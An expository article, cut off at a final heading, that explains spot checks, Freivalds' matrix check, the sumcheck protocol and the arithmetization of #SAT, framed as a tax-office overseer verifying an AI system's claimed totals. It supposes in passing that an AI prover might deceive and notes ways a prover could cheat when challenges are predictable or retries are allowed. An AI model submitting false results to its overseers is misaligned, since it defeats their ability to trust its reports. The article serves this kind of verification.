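# Can an overseer check an AI system's analysis of big data without re-running it? The sumcheck protocol and its limits

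## What does it mean to check a computation without repeating it?

Verifiable computation is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how one party can check the result of another party's computation with much less work than repeating it. Its main ideas date from the 1980s, when complexity theorists began to study proofs in the form of a conversation. One of those ideas, the sumcheck protocol, is a way to check the value of a sum with far more terms than anyone could add up, and many later systems build on it. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a client who stores data on an untrusted platform, asks the platform to compute something, and wants to check the answer. Anyone who gives a large dataset to a capable AI system to analyze is in much the same position.

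Suppose a tax office gives an AI system a billion payment records covering a million firms. The system reports the exact total of the payments and the number of triples of firms that all paid one another, which an investigator of circular invoicing would want to know. The official who oversees the work has to decide whether to believe both numbers, and has only an ordinary computer. Given some time, that computer could add the billion payments, but it could not feasibly go through the triples one by one, because a million firms form about 170 million billion of them.

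### Prover and verifier

In computer science terms, the AI system is the prover, which makes a claim, and the overseer is the verifier, which decides whether to believe it. The prover may be dishonest and may have any amount of computing power. The verifier follows the rules but has little time or memory. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between the two, after which the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. It needs two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted.

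Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. At the same conference, László Babai presented a similar kind of proof in which the verifier shows the prover all of its random choices.

Before that, according to the MIT notes, the idea of a proof had changed little since Euclid. A proof was a fixed text that a reader checks line by line. The new definition lets the reader ask randomly chosen questions but allows a small chance of error. Formally, the verifier must accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. These thresholds are arbitrary, because repeating the protocol makes errors less likely. In the protocols that matter here, an honest prover always passes, so the verifier can reject on a single failure. Twenty independent runs then reduce a 1/3 chance of accepting a false claim to (1/3)^20, about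 three in ten billion.

Soundness must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power that is trying to trick the verifier, as Thaler explains in *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*. So the overseer doesn't need to judge how capable the AI system is, or whether a false total would come from a bug, an invented figure or an intention to deceive.

The soundness error is a probability over the verifier's own coin tosses, not the share of accepted claims that are false. If a system makes only false claims, every claim the verifier accepts from it is false, even if the soundness error is one in a thousand. The tosses also have to be unpredictable, because a prover that can predict the verifier's questions can prepare a false claim to fit them.

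### What spot checks miss

The obvious way to use randomness is to redo a few pieces of the work and compare. If a fraction e of the pieces is wrong, one random check lands on a correct piece with probability 1 − e, and t independent checks all land on correct pieces with probability

(1 − e)^t.

Checking a random sample of records works very well when errors are common. If one record in a hundred is wrong, a thousand checks miss every error about four times in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction e of the records is wrong, 3/e checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the dataset, which is why auditors and pollsters can rely on samples.

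If only one of the billion records is wrong, a thousand checks will find it in about one audit in a million. The rule of thumb then gives three billion checks, more than reading every record once would take.

Whether one wrong record matters depends on the claim. One wrong age in a billion barely changes the average age, because ages have an upper limit. Payments have no such limit, so a prover can change an exact total by any amount with one invented payment. The total can also be false even if every record is correct. Suppose the system writes down a running total after each payment, and the overseer checks random steps of the addition. A cheating system can add correctly for half a billion steps, add an extra ten million once, and add correctly from there on. The final total is then off by ten million, although only one step is wrong.

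So redoing random pieces of the work can check claims that hold despite a few errors, but not exact totals. The overseer wants a way to rewrite the work so that one small error shows up almost everywhere, and polynomials provide one.

### Random points on a polynomial

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The standard example is the integers modulo a prime p, which are the numbers 0 to p − 1, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2 and 5 × 4 is 6. Dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. Working in a finite field keeps numbers from growing, avoids rounding, and lets the verifier pick an element at random with equal probability. If p is larger than any total that could occur, different totals stay different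 modulo p.

Nearly everything later depends on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable over one of these fields has at most d roots. This is because each root r contributes a factor (x − r), and more than d such factors would give the polynomial a degree greater than d. If two different polynomials have degree at most d, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so they agree at no more than d points. At a point chosen at random from the field F, they agree with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

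A nonzero polynomial of degree d can have more than d roots if the arithmetic isn't done in a field. For example, the integers modulo 6 aren't a field because 6 isn't prime, and there x² − x has degree 2 but is zero at 0, 1, 3 and 4.

This fact lets two data centres in different cities check whether their copies of the billion payments match. Each centre treats its payments as the coefficients of a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² and so on, and evaluates it at the same random x. Then they compare the two values. The degree is just under a billion, so with the prime 2^61 − 1, about 2.3 × 10^18, two different copies give the same value with probability below one in two billion. Each centre still has to read its whole copy, but it only has to send one number.

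That bound covers the worst case, in which someone has altered many payments to make the two polynomials agree at as many points as possible. A single altered payment is much easier to catch. The polynomials then differ by one term, c·x^i with c nonzero, which can be zero only at x = 0. Comparing them at any other point of the field therefore reveals the error, which a thousand spot checks would almost surely miss.

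Sumcheck works with polynomials in many variables, so it needs the multivariate version, called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. The total degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any of its terms, so x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂ has total degree 3. In Thaler's statement of the lemma, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, however many variables they have. A polynomial in several variables can have many zeros. For example, x₁x₂ is 0 whenever either variable is 0, so over the field with seven elements it agrees with the zero polynomial at 13 of the 49 points, just under the lemma's maximum of 14.

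### Freivalds' check

The classic example of this kind of check is a test for matrix products that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the late 1970s. Matrix products are common in data analysis. For example, computing the correlations between a table's columns involves multiplying the table by a copy of itself with the rows and columns swapped, and counting triples of firms that paid one another involves multiplying a who-paid-whom matrix by itself.

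Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover instead claims that the product is C, with rows (20, 21) and (43, 50). To check this without multiplying two matrices, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr.

If r = (1, 0), then Br = (5, 7) and A(Br) = (19, 43), while Cr = (20, 43). The first entries differ, so the verifier rejects. If r = (1, 1), then Br = (11, 15), and A(Br) and Cr are both (41, 93), so the verifier accepts the false claim. The two wrong entries in C are in the same row, one too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, so the errors cancel when the entries are added. The vector (0, 1) also exposes the error but (0, 0) can't expose any error, so two of the four possible vectors catch the prover.

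The chance of missing an error is also at most one half for matrices of any size. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry. With every other bit of r fixed, switching the bit that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's result by exactly that entry, so at most one of the two settings can give zero. Twenty fresh random vectors bring the chance of missing an error below one in a million. The example also shows why the vectors have to be fresh, since a prover that knew r would be (1, 1) could choose errors that cancel.

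The verifier can avoid repeating the test by drawing the entries of r from a whole finite field F instead of from 0 and 1. A wrong product then passes with probability at most 1/|F|, the bound that *Maverick* (2026) uses in a system for checking outsourced language-model computations. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives a variant that builds the vector (r, r², …, rⁿ) from one random number r. Multiplying each row of AB − C by this vector gives a polynomial in r, so the fact about roots applies directly. In the example above, the faulty row gives r² − r, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Over the field with 2^61 − 1 elements, the wrong product therefore passes for only two of about 2.3 × 10^18 possible values of r.

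The check requires three products of a matrix with a vector, each taking about n² multiplications for n-by-n matrices. For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to multiply A by B using the schoolbook method. The saving depends on B being a full matrix. *Maverick* points out that checking whether A times a single vector b gives c takes as much work as computing the product.

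A human reviewer can run the same test on a product that a language model supplies, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calculates how many rounds to ask for when the reviewer has a fixed budget of effort. In its example, only five rounds will do. With four or fewer, the risk of accepting a wrong product is too high, and with six or more, the reviewer can put so little effort into each round that correct products fail too often. Another round always improves soundness in theory, but a reviewer's limited effort is a reason to prefer the large field, which needs fewer rounds.

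### Is checking really cheaper than multiplying?

Until late 2026 nobody could prove that Freivalds' check saves a substantial amount of work. The schoolbook method of multiplying matrices takes about n³ steps, but faster methods exist. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power such that about n^ω arithmetic operations suffice, up to arbitrarily small margins. Maier (2026) traces its history in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Volker Strassen lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.81 in 1969, and later work lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. ω can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. If they had been right, multiplying would have taken hardly more steps than checking, at least for very large matrices.

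They were wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm that reaches the bound, and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derived it over every field, including the finite ones where these checks take place. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method does better, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Aaronson called this lower bound the bigger shock, because he had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof independently, and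 it passed two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

For large matrices, checking a product takes about n² steps and computing it takes about n^2.25, and no future algorithm will close the gap. At sizes people use, the guaranteed gap is modest. The OpenAI paper also states a bound for each size, which the Lean version doesn't cover. It says that computing the product takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with 300 million for the check. In practice the gap is far larger, because nobody can use the fastest known methods. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning its hidden constants are enormous, so the programs people actually run stay much closer to n³.

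The saving comes entirely from randomness. Chen proved that if a verifier uses only arithmetic and comparisons, with no randomness, and must correctly decide for every triple of real matrices whether the third is the product of the first two, then the number of operations it needs grows with the same exponent as matrix multiplication. An overseer who accepts no chance of error therefore gains little by checking the product instead of recomputing it.

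Freivalds' check has a drawback for the tax office: even with randomness, the verifier needs the whole product matrix. With a million firms, that matrix has a trillion entries, and the official only wants the number of triples. Thaler notes that Freivalds' check requires the prover to send all n² entries, whereas a protocol built on sumcheck can check a claim about a single number with communication that grows only with the logarithm of n.

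## How does sumcheck verify a sum with exponentially many terms?

The number of triples of firms that all paid one another comes from a sum with a billion billion terms, one for each ordered choice of three firms. A term is 1 if the three firms all paid one another and 0 otherwise. The sum counts every triple six times, once for each ordering, so the official divides it by six. Sumcheck lets a prover convince a verifier of the value of such a sum, provided the terms are values of a polynomial.

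Let g be a polynomial in v variables over a finite field F. The prover claims that the values of g at all inputs made of zeros and ones add up to H:

H = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xᵥ), with each xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

The sum has 2^v terms, so each extra variable doubles its length, and 60 variables give about 1.15 billion billion. The verifier needs to know the highest power of each variable in g and be able to find the value of g at one point. Rewriting a question about logic as such a polynomial is a separate step called arithmetization.

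### Two halves, one claim

A natural way to check a long sum is to split it into the terms with x₁ = 0 and the terms with x₁ = 1. The prover states both half-sums, and the verifier tests whether they add up to H. If H is false and the test still passes, at least one half-sum is false, but the verifier doesn't know which. Checking both halves in the same way doubles the number of claims each round, until the verifier is checking all 2^v terms. If the verifier instead checks one half at random, it misses the error whenever the prover has put all of it in the other half.

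Kalai (2025), in *The Sum-Check Protocol*, points out that this coin-tossing version loses soundness. In each round, the probability that a false claim leads to another false claim may be as low as 1/2. Over 60 rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching the prover falls to about one in a billion billion, because the procedure amounts to a spot check of one random term.

Sumcheck merges the two half-sums into one claim. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) in one variable, whose value at 0 is the first half-sum and whose value at 1 is the second. The verifier then picks a random element of the field and continues with the polynomial's value there. If the prover gets either half-sum wrong, it has sent the wrong polynomial, which differs from the correct one at almost every element of the field because both have low degree.

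Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced this step of replacing claims about a polynomial at two points with a claim about one new point in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). They used it to check the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all the ways of pairing its rows with its columns. In *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), Babai describes the method with Merlin as the prover and King Arthur as the verifier. Once Merlin has misstated one permanent, he has to keep misstating the permanents of smaller and smaller matrices, until he is wrong about a matrix with a single entry, which Arthur can read himself. Babai also adapts the method to sums over zeros and ones.

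### The rounds

The protocol has one round for each variable.

1. The prover sends a polynomial s₁(X). If the prover is honest, this is the sum of g(X, x₂, …, xᵥ) over all zeros and ones for x₂ to xᵥ, with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that the degree of s₁ is no higher than the degree of g in x₁, and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H. If either test fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier picks a random element r₁ of the field, the challenge, and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that g(r₁, x₂, …, xᵥ), summed over the remaining variables, equals s₁(r₁).
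4. The two parties treat this new claim in the same way. In round j the prover sends sⱼ(X), and the verifier tests whether sⱼ(0) + sⱼ(1) equals the value left over from the round before, sⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁).
5. After v rounds every variable has a random value and nothing remains to be summed. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) and accepts if it equals sᵥ(rᵥ).

Each round halves the number of terms. The verifier never computes any of the sums itself, and it evaluates g only once.

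### An honest run

Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) illustrates the protocol with the polynomial g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. Its values at the eight inputs where each variable is 0 or 1 add up to 12. The four inputs with x₁ = 0 contribute 1, and the four with x₁ = 1 contribute 11. All arithmetic in this example is modulo 101.

For the first message, the prover keeps x₁ as a variable X and adds the polynomials for the four settings of x₂ and x₃, which are 2X³, 2X³ + X, 2X³ and 2X³ + X + 1. The sum is s₁(X) = 8X³ + 2X + 1. The verifier computes s₁(0) = 1 and s₁(1) = 11, which add up to the claimed total of 12.

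Suppose the verifier draws the challenge 4. Then s₁(4) = 521, which is 16 modulo 101, so the prover now has to show that the four values of g(4, x₂, x₃) add up to 16. With x₁ = 4, the term 2x₁³ is 128, or 27 modulo 101. The prover sums over x₃, leaving x₂ as the variable X, and sends the result, 58 + X. The verifier adds its values at 0 and 1, which are 58 and 59, and gets 117, or 16 modulo 101.

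If the next challenge is 10, the new claimed sum is 68. Only x₃ is left, so the prover sends g(4, 10, X) = 27 + 14X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 41, which add up to 68. The verifier then draws 6 as the last challenge. At 6, the prover's polynomial equals 111, which is 10 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(4, 10, 6) = 128 + 24 + 60 = 212, which is also 10 modulo 101, so it accepts.

An honest prover would pass in the same way with any other challenges.

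### A dishonest run

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. If it sent the true polynomial, 8X³ + 2X + 1, the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 12 and the verifier would reject at once. So it sends 8X³ + 3X + 1, which passes the first test because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12, which add up to 13.

At the challenge 4, the false polynomial gives 525, which is 20 modulo 101, while the true polynomial gives 16. The prover now has to defend 20. Sending the true second polynomial, 58 + X, would fail the verifier's check because it adds up to 16. The prover needs another false polynomial, of degree at most 1, that adds up to 20, such as 58 + 5X. The table shows the run to the end, with the same challenges as before.

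| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Challenge | True value | Value to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 58 + X | 58 + 5X | 10 | 68 | 7 |
| 3 | 27 + 14X | 27 + 54X | 6 | 10 | 48 |

All three round tests pass. Then the verifier computes g(4, 10, 6), gets 10 where the prover needs 48, and rejects.

The prover could have got the verifier to accept the false sum of 13 if the first challenge had been 0. The true and false polynomials of the first round differ by X, so they agree only at 0, where both equal 1. The prover's next claim would then have been true, and it could have answered honestly from then on. The false polynomials in rounds 2 and 3 also agree with the true ones only at 0, so in each round one of the 101 possible challenges would have let the prover succeed.

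### Why a false claim almost never survives

The soundness proof counts these lucky challenges. Write d₁, …, dᵥ for the degrees of g in its variables. If the claimed sum is false, then no prover can make the verifier accept with probability greater than

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dᵥ)/|F|.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. When no variables are left, the claim is about a single number, and the verifier makes no error because it compares that number with g directly.

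Suppose the polynomial has v variables, H is false, and the prover sends t(X) in the first round. If t is the true polynomial s₁, then t(0) + t(1) equals the true sum, not H, so the verifier rejects. If t differs from s₁, then t − s₁ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d₁, so it has at most d₁ roots. The random challenge is one of these roots with probability at most d₁/|F|. If it isn't, the prover has to defend another false claim, about a polynomial with v − 1 variables. By the induction hypothesis, the verifier accepts that claim with probability at most (d₂ + … + dᵥ)/|F|. Adding the two probabilities gives the bound.

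In the example the degrees are 3, 1 and 1, so the error is at most 5/101, or 4.95%. The prover above had a lower chance of escaping because its first false polynomial had only one lucky challenge, and the degree allows three. It could have sent 45X³ + 71X² + 55X + 22, which also adds up to 13 and agrees with the true polynomial at 2, 3 and 4. With that opening and one lucky challenge in each later round, it would escape with probability 4.88%, the highest any prover can achieve here. This figure comes from multiplying the chances of being caught in each round, as in a set of student notes from MIT, instead of adding the chances of escape.

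Even a simple false polynomial can match the true one at as many points as the degree bound allows. In an example from the slides *Lecture 4*, the true first polynomial is X² and the prover sends 2X. They agree at 0 and 2, the maximum for different polynomials of degree at most 2.

An error of almost 5% is too high for an audit, but a larger field reduces it. Modulo the 61-bit prime 2^61 − 1, the same lie gives 525 at the challenge 4, where the true value is 521, and the error bound falls to 5 divided by 2.3 × 10^18, about two in a billion billion. The messages have the same form but contain longer numbers. Fourteen independent runs modulo 101 would reduce the error about as much, but the verifier still could not distinguish a claim of 113 from a claim of 12, because the two are equal modulo 101.

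A more capable AI system can choose its false polynomials more cleverly, but it can't give a polynomial more roots than its degree.

The argument relies on the verifier's degree test, which rejects any first message with a power above X³. Without this test, a prover could add the polynomial 1 − X^100 to the true first message. Modulo 101, that polynomial is 1 at X = 0 and 0 at every other element of the field. The altered message would therefore have values of 2 and 11 at 0 and 1, which add up to 13, and would agree with the true message at 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

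Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, wrote out the proofs of completeness and soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking system like Lean. They were motivated by mistakes in the designs or security analyses of several published proof systems, including one that affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. Their theorem bounds the error by the number of variables times the total degree, divided by the size of the field. For Thaler's polynomial that gives 9/101, which is looser than the bound from adding up the degrees one variable at a time. The proof covers the mathematics of the protocol, so an overseer still has to trust the software that runs the verifier's tests.

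### When the prover learns the challenge

The order of the messages matters as much as the randomness. The prover must commit to a polynomial before it sees the challenge. If it knew that the first challenge would be 4, it could send 45X³ + 71X² + 55X + 22, which passes the test with the false claim of 13 and equals 16 at X = 4, just as the correct polynomial does. The prover could then answer every later challenge honestly, and the verifier would accept the false total with certainty.

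The same thing happens if the challenges come from a predictable random number generator, if the verifier reuses the challenges of an earlier audit, or if the prover can withdraw a message after seeing the reply. In the formal definition that Garvía Bosshard and colleagues use, only the verifier has access to the random numbers until it sends them. The verifier's messages are just random field elements, and anyone may read them once they are sent.

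Anyone can forge a perfect transcript for a false sum by choosing the challenges first and fitting the polynomials to them. A saved transcript therefore convinces only people who trust that the prover did not know the challenges in advance. Kalai notes, however, that cryptography can make protocols of this kind non-interactive, because the verifier sends only random numbers.

A prover can also get a false claim accepted by trying repeatedly, and an AI system can make many attempts with little computation. Modulo 101, a prover that may start again after each rejection needs about twenty attempts on average to succeed. Modulo 2^61 − 1, the probability that any of a billion attempts succeeds is only about two in a billion.

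### What it costs

The verifier's work grows with the number of variables, while the prover's grows with the number of terms. The table compares Thaler's example with a sum over 60 variables in which g has degree 2 in each variable.

| | Example modulo 101 | 60 variables, modulo 2^61 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in the sum | 8 | 1.15 billion billion |
| Rounds | 3 | 60 |
| Numbers the prover sends after its claim | 8 | 180 |
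| Numbers the verifier sends | 2 | 59 |
| Evaluations of g by the verifier | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluations of g by the prover | 22 | 3.5 billion billion |
| Bound on the soundness error | 5/101 | about 5 × 10^−17 |

A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, so over v rounds the prover sends v numbers plus as many more as the degrees of its polynomials add up to. The verifier sends one challenge per round, though it doesn't need to send the last one. For the sum over 60 variables, all the messages together take less than two kilobytes.

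When s has degree 2, the verifier needs two multiplications and five additions per round to compute s(0) + s(1) and the value of s at the challenge. Over 60 rounds, it does 120 multiplications and 300 additions, plus the one evaluation of g.

The prover has to do the summing. In the example, it can describe its first polynomial by computing the values at four points, each of which is a sum of four terms. The next round needs two values with two terms each, and the last needs two values with one term each, for a total of 22 term evaluations. Because the number of terms in each value halves every round, Thaler shows that the total stays within a constant factor of the work needed to compute the sum itself, as long as the degrees are small. With degree 2, the factor is about three.

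A constant factor doesn't help if the sum itself is too large to compute. At a billion evaluations a second, one machine would need about 110 years for the sum over 60 variables. With 300 variables, no computer could do the honest prover's work, although the verifier would still need only 300 short rounds. Provers can often save work by exploiting the structure of g, for example when it is a product of a few polynomials with degree at most 1 in each variable. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest current systems for short, non-interactive proofs are fast because they use sumcheck in this way.

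### The evaluation that remains

The round tests alone prove nothing about g. A prover that claims 13 could ignore g and send the constant 57 in the first round, 79 in the second and 90 in the third. Modulo 101, 57 + 57 is 13, 79 + 79 is 57, and 90 + 90 is 79, so every round test passes whatever the challenges are. This works for any claimed sum, because every number can be halved modulo an odd prime. The verifier uses g only in the last step, when it compares 90 with g(4, 10, 6) = 10.

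In an example from the MIT lecture notes, the final step also catches a prover that started with a true claim. The polynomial is x₁ + x₂ modulo 7. The prover answers the first round honestly but sends 4X in the second, where the true polynomial is 5 + X. Each polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the round test passes. At the challenge 3, the prover's polynomial equals 5, but the verifier computes 1 from the original polynomial and rejects.

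Thaler points out that the verifier can run all the rounds knowing only the degree bounds on g, as long as it can later find the value of g at the random point. The prover, however, needs the full polynomial from the start.

Sumcheck turns a claim about 2^v values of g into a claim about one value, so the difficulty of an audit depends on how hard that value is to compute. It is almost never a term of the original sum, because a random challenge modulo 2^61 − 1 is practically certain not to be 0 or 1. The verifier therefore needs g at a point that corresponds to no firm or payment. Computing this takes a few multiplications if g is a short formula like Thaler's. But if g is built from a billion payments, nearly every payment affects the value, and an overseer working alone would have to read them all.

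The overseer can't just trust the AI system's value for g at the random point. In the dishonest run, the prover would say that g(4, 10, 6) is 48, and the false total of 13 would pass. But the prover can also prove the value it states. In several of the protocols that Thaler describes, the value of g at the random point is itself a sum over a simpler polynomial. The two parties run sumcheck again on that sum, and repeat this until they reach a value that the verifier can compute for itself.

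## How does counting satisfying assignments become a sum that can be checked?

In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier can easily compute the final value without help if a short formula gives every term of the sum. The best-known sum of this kind counts the solutions of a logical formula.

A Boolean formula combines true/false variables with the operations AND, OR and NOT. An assignment gives every variable a truth value, and satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. #SAT, pronounced "sharp SAT", is the problem of counting the satisfying assignments. The tax office would face this problem if a firm's right to a rebate depended on 60 yes-or-no facts and the AI system reported how many of the 2^60 combinations qualify.

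A prover can show that a formula has a satisfying assignment by writing one down, and the verifier can check it by substitution. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked certificates like this one. An exact count is harder to certify. A list of K satisfying assignments proves that there are at least K, but it doesn't rule out others, and it may be exponentially long. Even a count of zero is hard to certify, because no known type of short certificate works for every unsatisfiable formula. Lund and colleagues note that researchers don't expect one to exist.

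Asking the prover questions doesn't help if the questions are predictable, because the prover could write out the whole conversation in advance and the transcript would be a short certificate. A proof of an exact count therefore seems to need random questions.

### From logic to arithmetic

Arithmetization turns the formula into a polynomial. It writes 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces each logical operation with an arithmetic one:

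- NOT x becomes 1 − x.
- x AND y becomes xy.
- x OR y becomes x + y − xy.

Take the formula (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃). The part before the AND becomes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. In the other part, 1 − x₁ stands for NOT x₁, and the rule for OR gives (1 − x₁) + x₃ − (1 − x₁)x₃, which simplifies to 1 − x₁ + x₁x₃. The AND multiplies the two results:

g = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

If x₁ is false, the formula is true exactly when x₂ is true, and x₃ can have either value. If x₁ is true, the formula is true exactly when x₃ is true, and x₂ can have either value. That makes four satisfying assignments. The polynomial g is 1 at these four inputs and 0 at the other four, so the count equals the sum of g over all eight inputs, which sumcheck can verify.

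For the first message, the honest prover keeps x₁ as a variable X and sums over x₂ and x₃. The factor with x₂ sums to 1 + X, and the factor with x₃ sums to 2 − X. Their product is 2 + X − X². It equals 2 at X = 0 and 2 at X = 1, which are the numbers of satisfying assignments with x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, so the total is 4.

The rule for OR subtracts xy so that a statement with two true parts counts only once. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory, Lecture 18*, begins with a simpler version that replaces OR with plain addition. The example then becomes (x₁ + x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₃), whose values add up to 6. This total is zero only if the formula has no satisfying assignment, so it can be used to prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. It doesn't give the number of satisfying assignments, because it counts some of them twice.

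### Setting a truth value to 57

The verifier's first challenge might be 57. A yes-or-no fact about a firm can't have the value 57, but g is a polynomial, so it can still be evaluated there. The table shows g's values modulo 101.

| x₂, x₃ | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 57 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 42 |

The column for 57 doesn't count anything, but its sum still has to match the prover's first message, 2 + X − X², at X = 57. It does, since both are 42.

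Allowing challenges such as 57, rather than only 0 and 1, makes the verifier more likely to catch a false claim. Suppose the prover invents a satisfying assignment with x₁ true and claims a total of five. It needs a polynomial that equals 2 at 0 and 3 at 1, such as 2 + 2X − X². If the verifier could only set x₁ to true or false, it would miss the lie whenever it chose false. At 57, the prover's polynomial gives 99 instead of 42, and it agrees with the correct polynomial at only one of the 101 possible challenges, 0.

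The effect is larger with more variables. A formula that is true only when all 60 of its variables are true has the polynomial x₁x₂…x₆₀. A verifier that tried random truth assignments would find the one solution about once in 10^18 tries. At a random point modulo 2^61 − 1, the product is zero only if one of the 60 numbers is zero, which happens with probability below 3 in 10^17. The single satisfying assignment therefore makes the polynomial nonzero at almost every point, even though the polynomial is zero at every other truth assignment.

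After the last round, the verifier needs the value of g at the random point, which it can compute from the formula. With the challenges 57, 20 and 3, x₁ OR x₂ is 57 + 20 − 1140, or 48 modulo 101. NOT x₁ is 45, and combining it with x₃ = 3 by the rule for OR gives 14. The AND multiplies 48 by 14, which gives 66 modulo 101. If the prover is honest, its remaining messages are 97 + 50X and 39 + 9X. The second also equals 66 at X = 3, so the verifier accepts.

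### The degree and the prime

In the standard version of the problem, a formula with n variables consists of m clauses joined by AND. Each clause joins three literals by OR, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is false only if all three literals a, b and c are false, so its polynomial is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

Each literal has degree 1, so a clause has degree at most 3. The AND of the m clauses becomes their product, and multiplying polynomials adds their degrees, so g has total degree at most 3m.

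The bound on the soundness error depends on the degrees of g in its separate variables. The degree in a variable is at most the number of times the variable appears in the formula. Since m clauses have room for 3m literals, these degrees add up to at most 3m. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, a false count therefore passes with probability at most

3m/p.

This holds if the verifier enforces a separate degree limit for each variable. Katz allows degree 3m in every round, which gives the looser bound 3mn/p.

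The prime also has to be larger than 2^n, the largest possible count, so that the count can't wrap around. For example, x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ has seven satisfying assignments. Modulo 7, 7 equals 0, so an honest run of the protocol would confirm that the formula has none. *Arithmetization in probabilistic proof systems* (Goldreich, 2024) uses a field with between 2^n and 2^(n+1) elements. Its elements are only about n bits long, so the verifier can still calculate with them quickly.

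A prime just above 2^n is large enough for long formulas, but not for short ones. In the example with three variables, the degrees add up to 4, so the error bound modulo 11 would be 4/11. The verifier can reduce it by choosing a larger prime. The prover may also propose the prime, as in Katz's version, but then the verifier has to check that the number is prime, because the bound on the number of roots can fail if it isn't.

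Suppose the tax office's rebate rule has 60 variables and 250 clauses. The prime p = 2^61 − 1 is large enough, and the error is at most 750/p, or about 3 in 10^16. The prover sends at most 810 numbers, or about six kilobytes. The verifier needs about 750 multiplications for the final check, because it evaluates the clauses one at a time. It could never write g out as a list of terms, because multiplying out 250 clauses with seven terms each would produce more than 10^211 products.

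### Every problem in coNP

#SAT is in IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. The verifier in the #SAT protocol runs for n rounds, reads short messages and evaluates the formula once, all in polynomial time. It always accepts the true count from an honest prover and almost always rejects a false count.

The result extends to every problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One such problem is whether a formula is unsatisfiable, because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Every other problem in coNP can be translated into this one. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its count is zero, so the two parties can run sumcheck with a claimed sum of 0. In an example from Lund and colleagues, a prover can convince a verifier that three colors are not enough to color a certain network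 so that no two neighbors match.

The protocol uses one round for each variable, and a fixed number of rounds probably wouldn't be enough. If every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes above NP and coNP, would collapse to one of its lowest levels, which most researchers consider unlikely. The protocol can use fewer rounds if the messages are longer. Goldreich estimates that combining the variables in groups of four would cut the number of rounds to a quarter and make the communication about four times as long.

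### A surprise in December 1989

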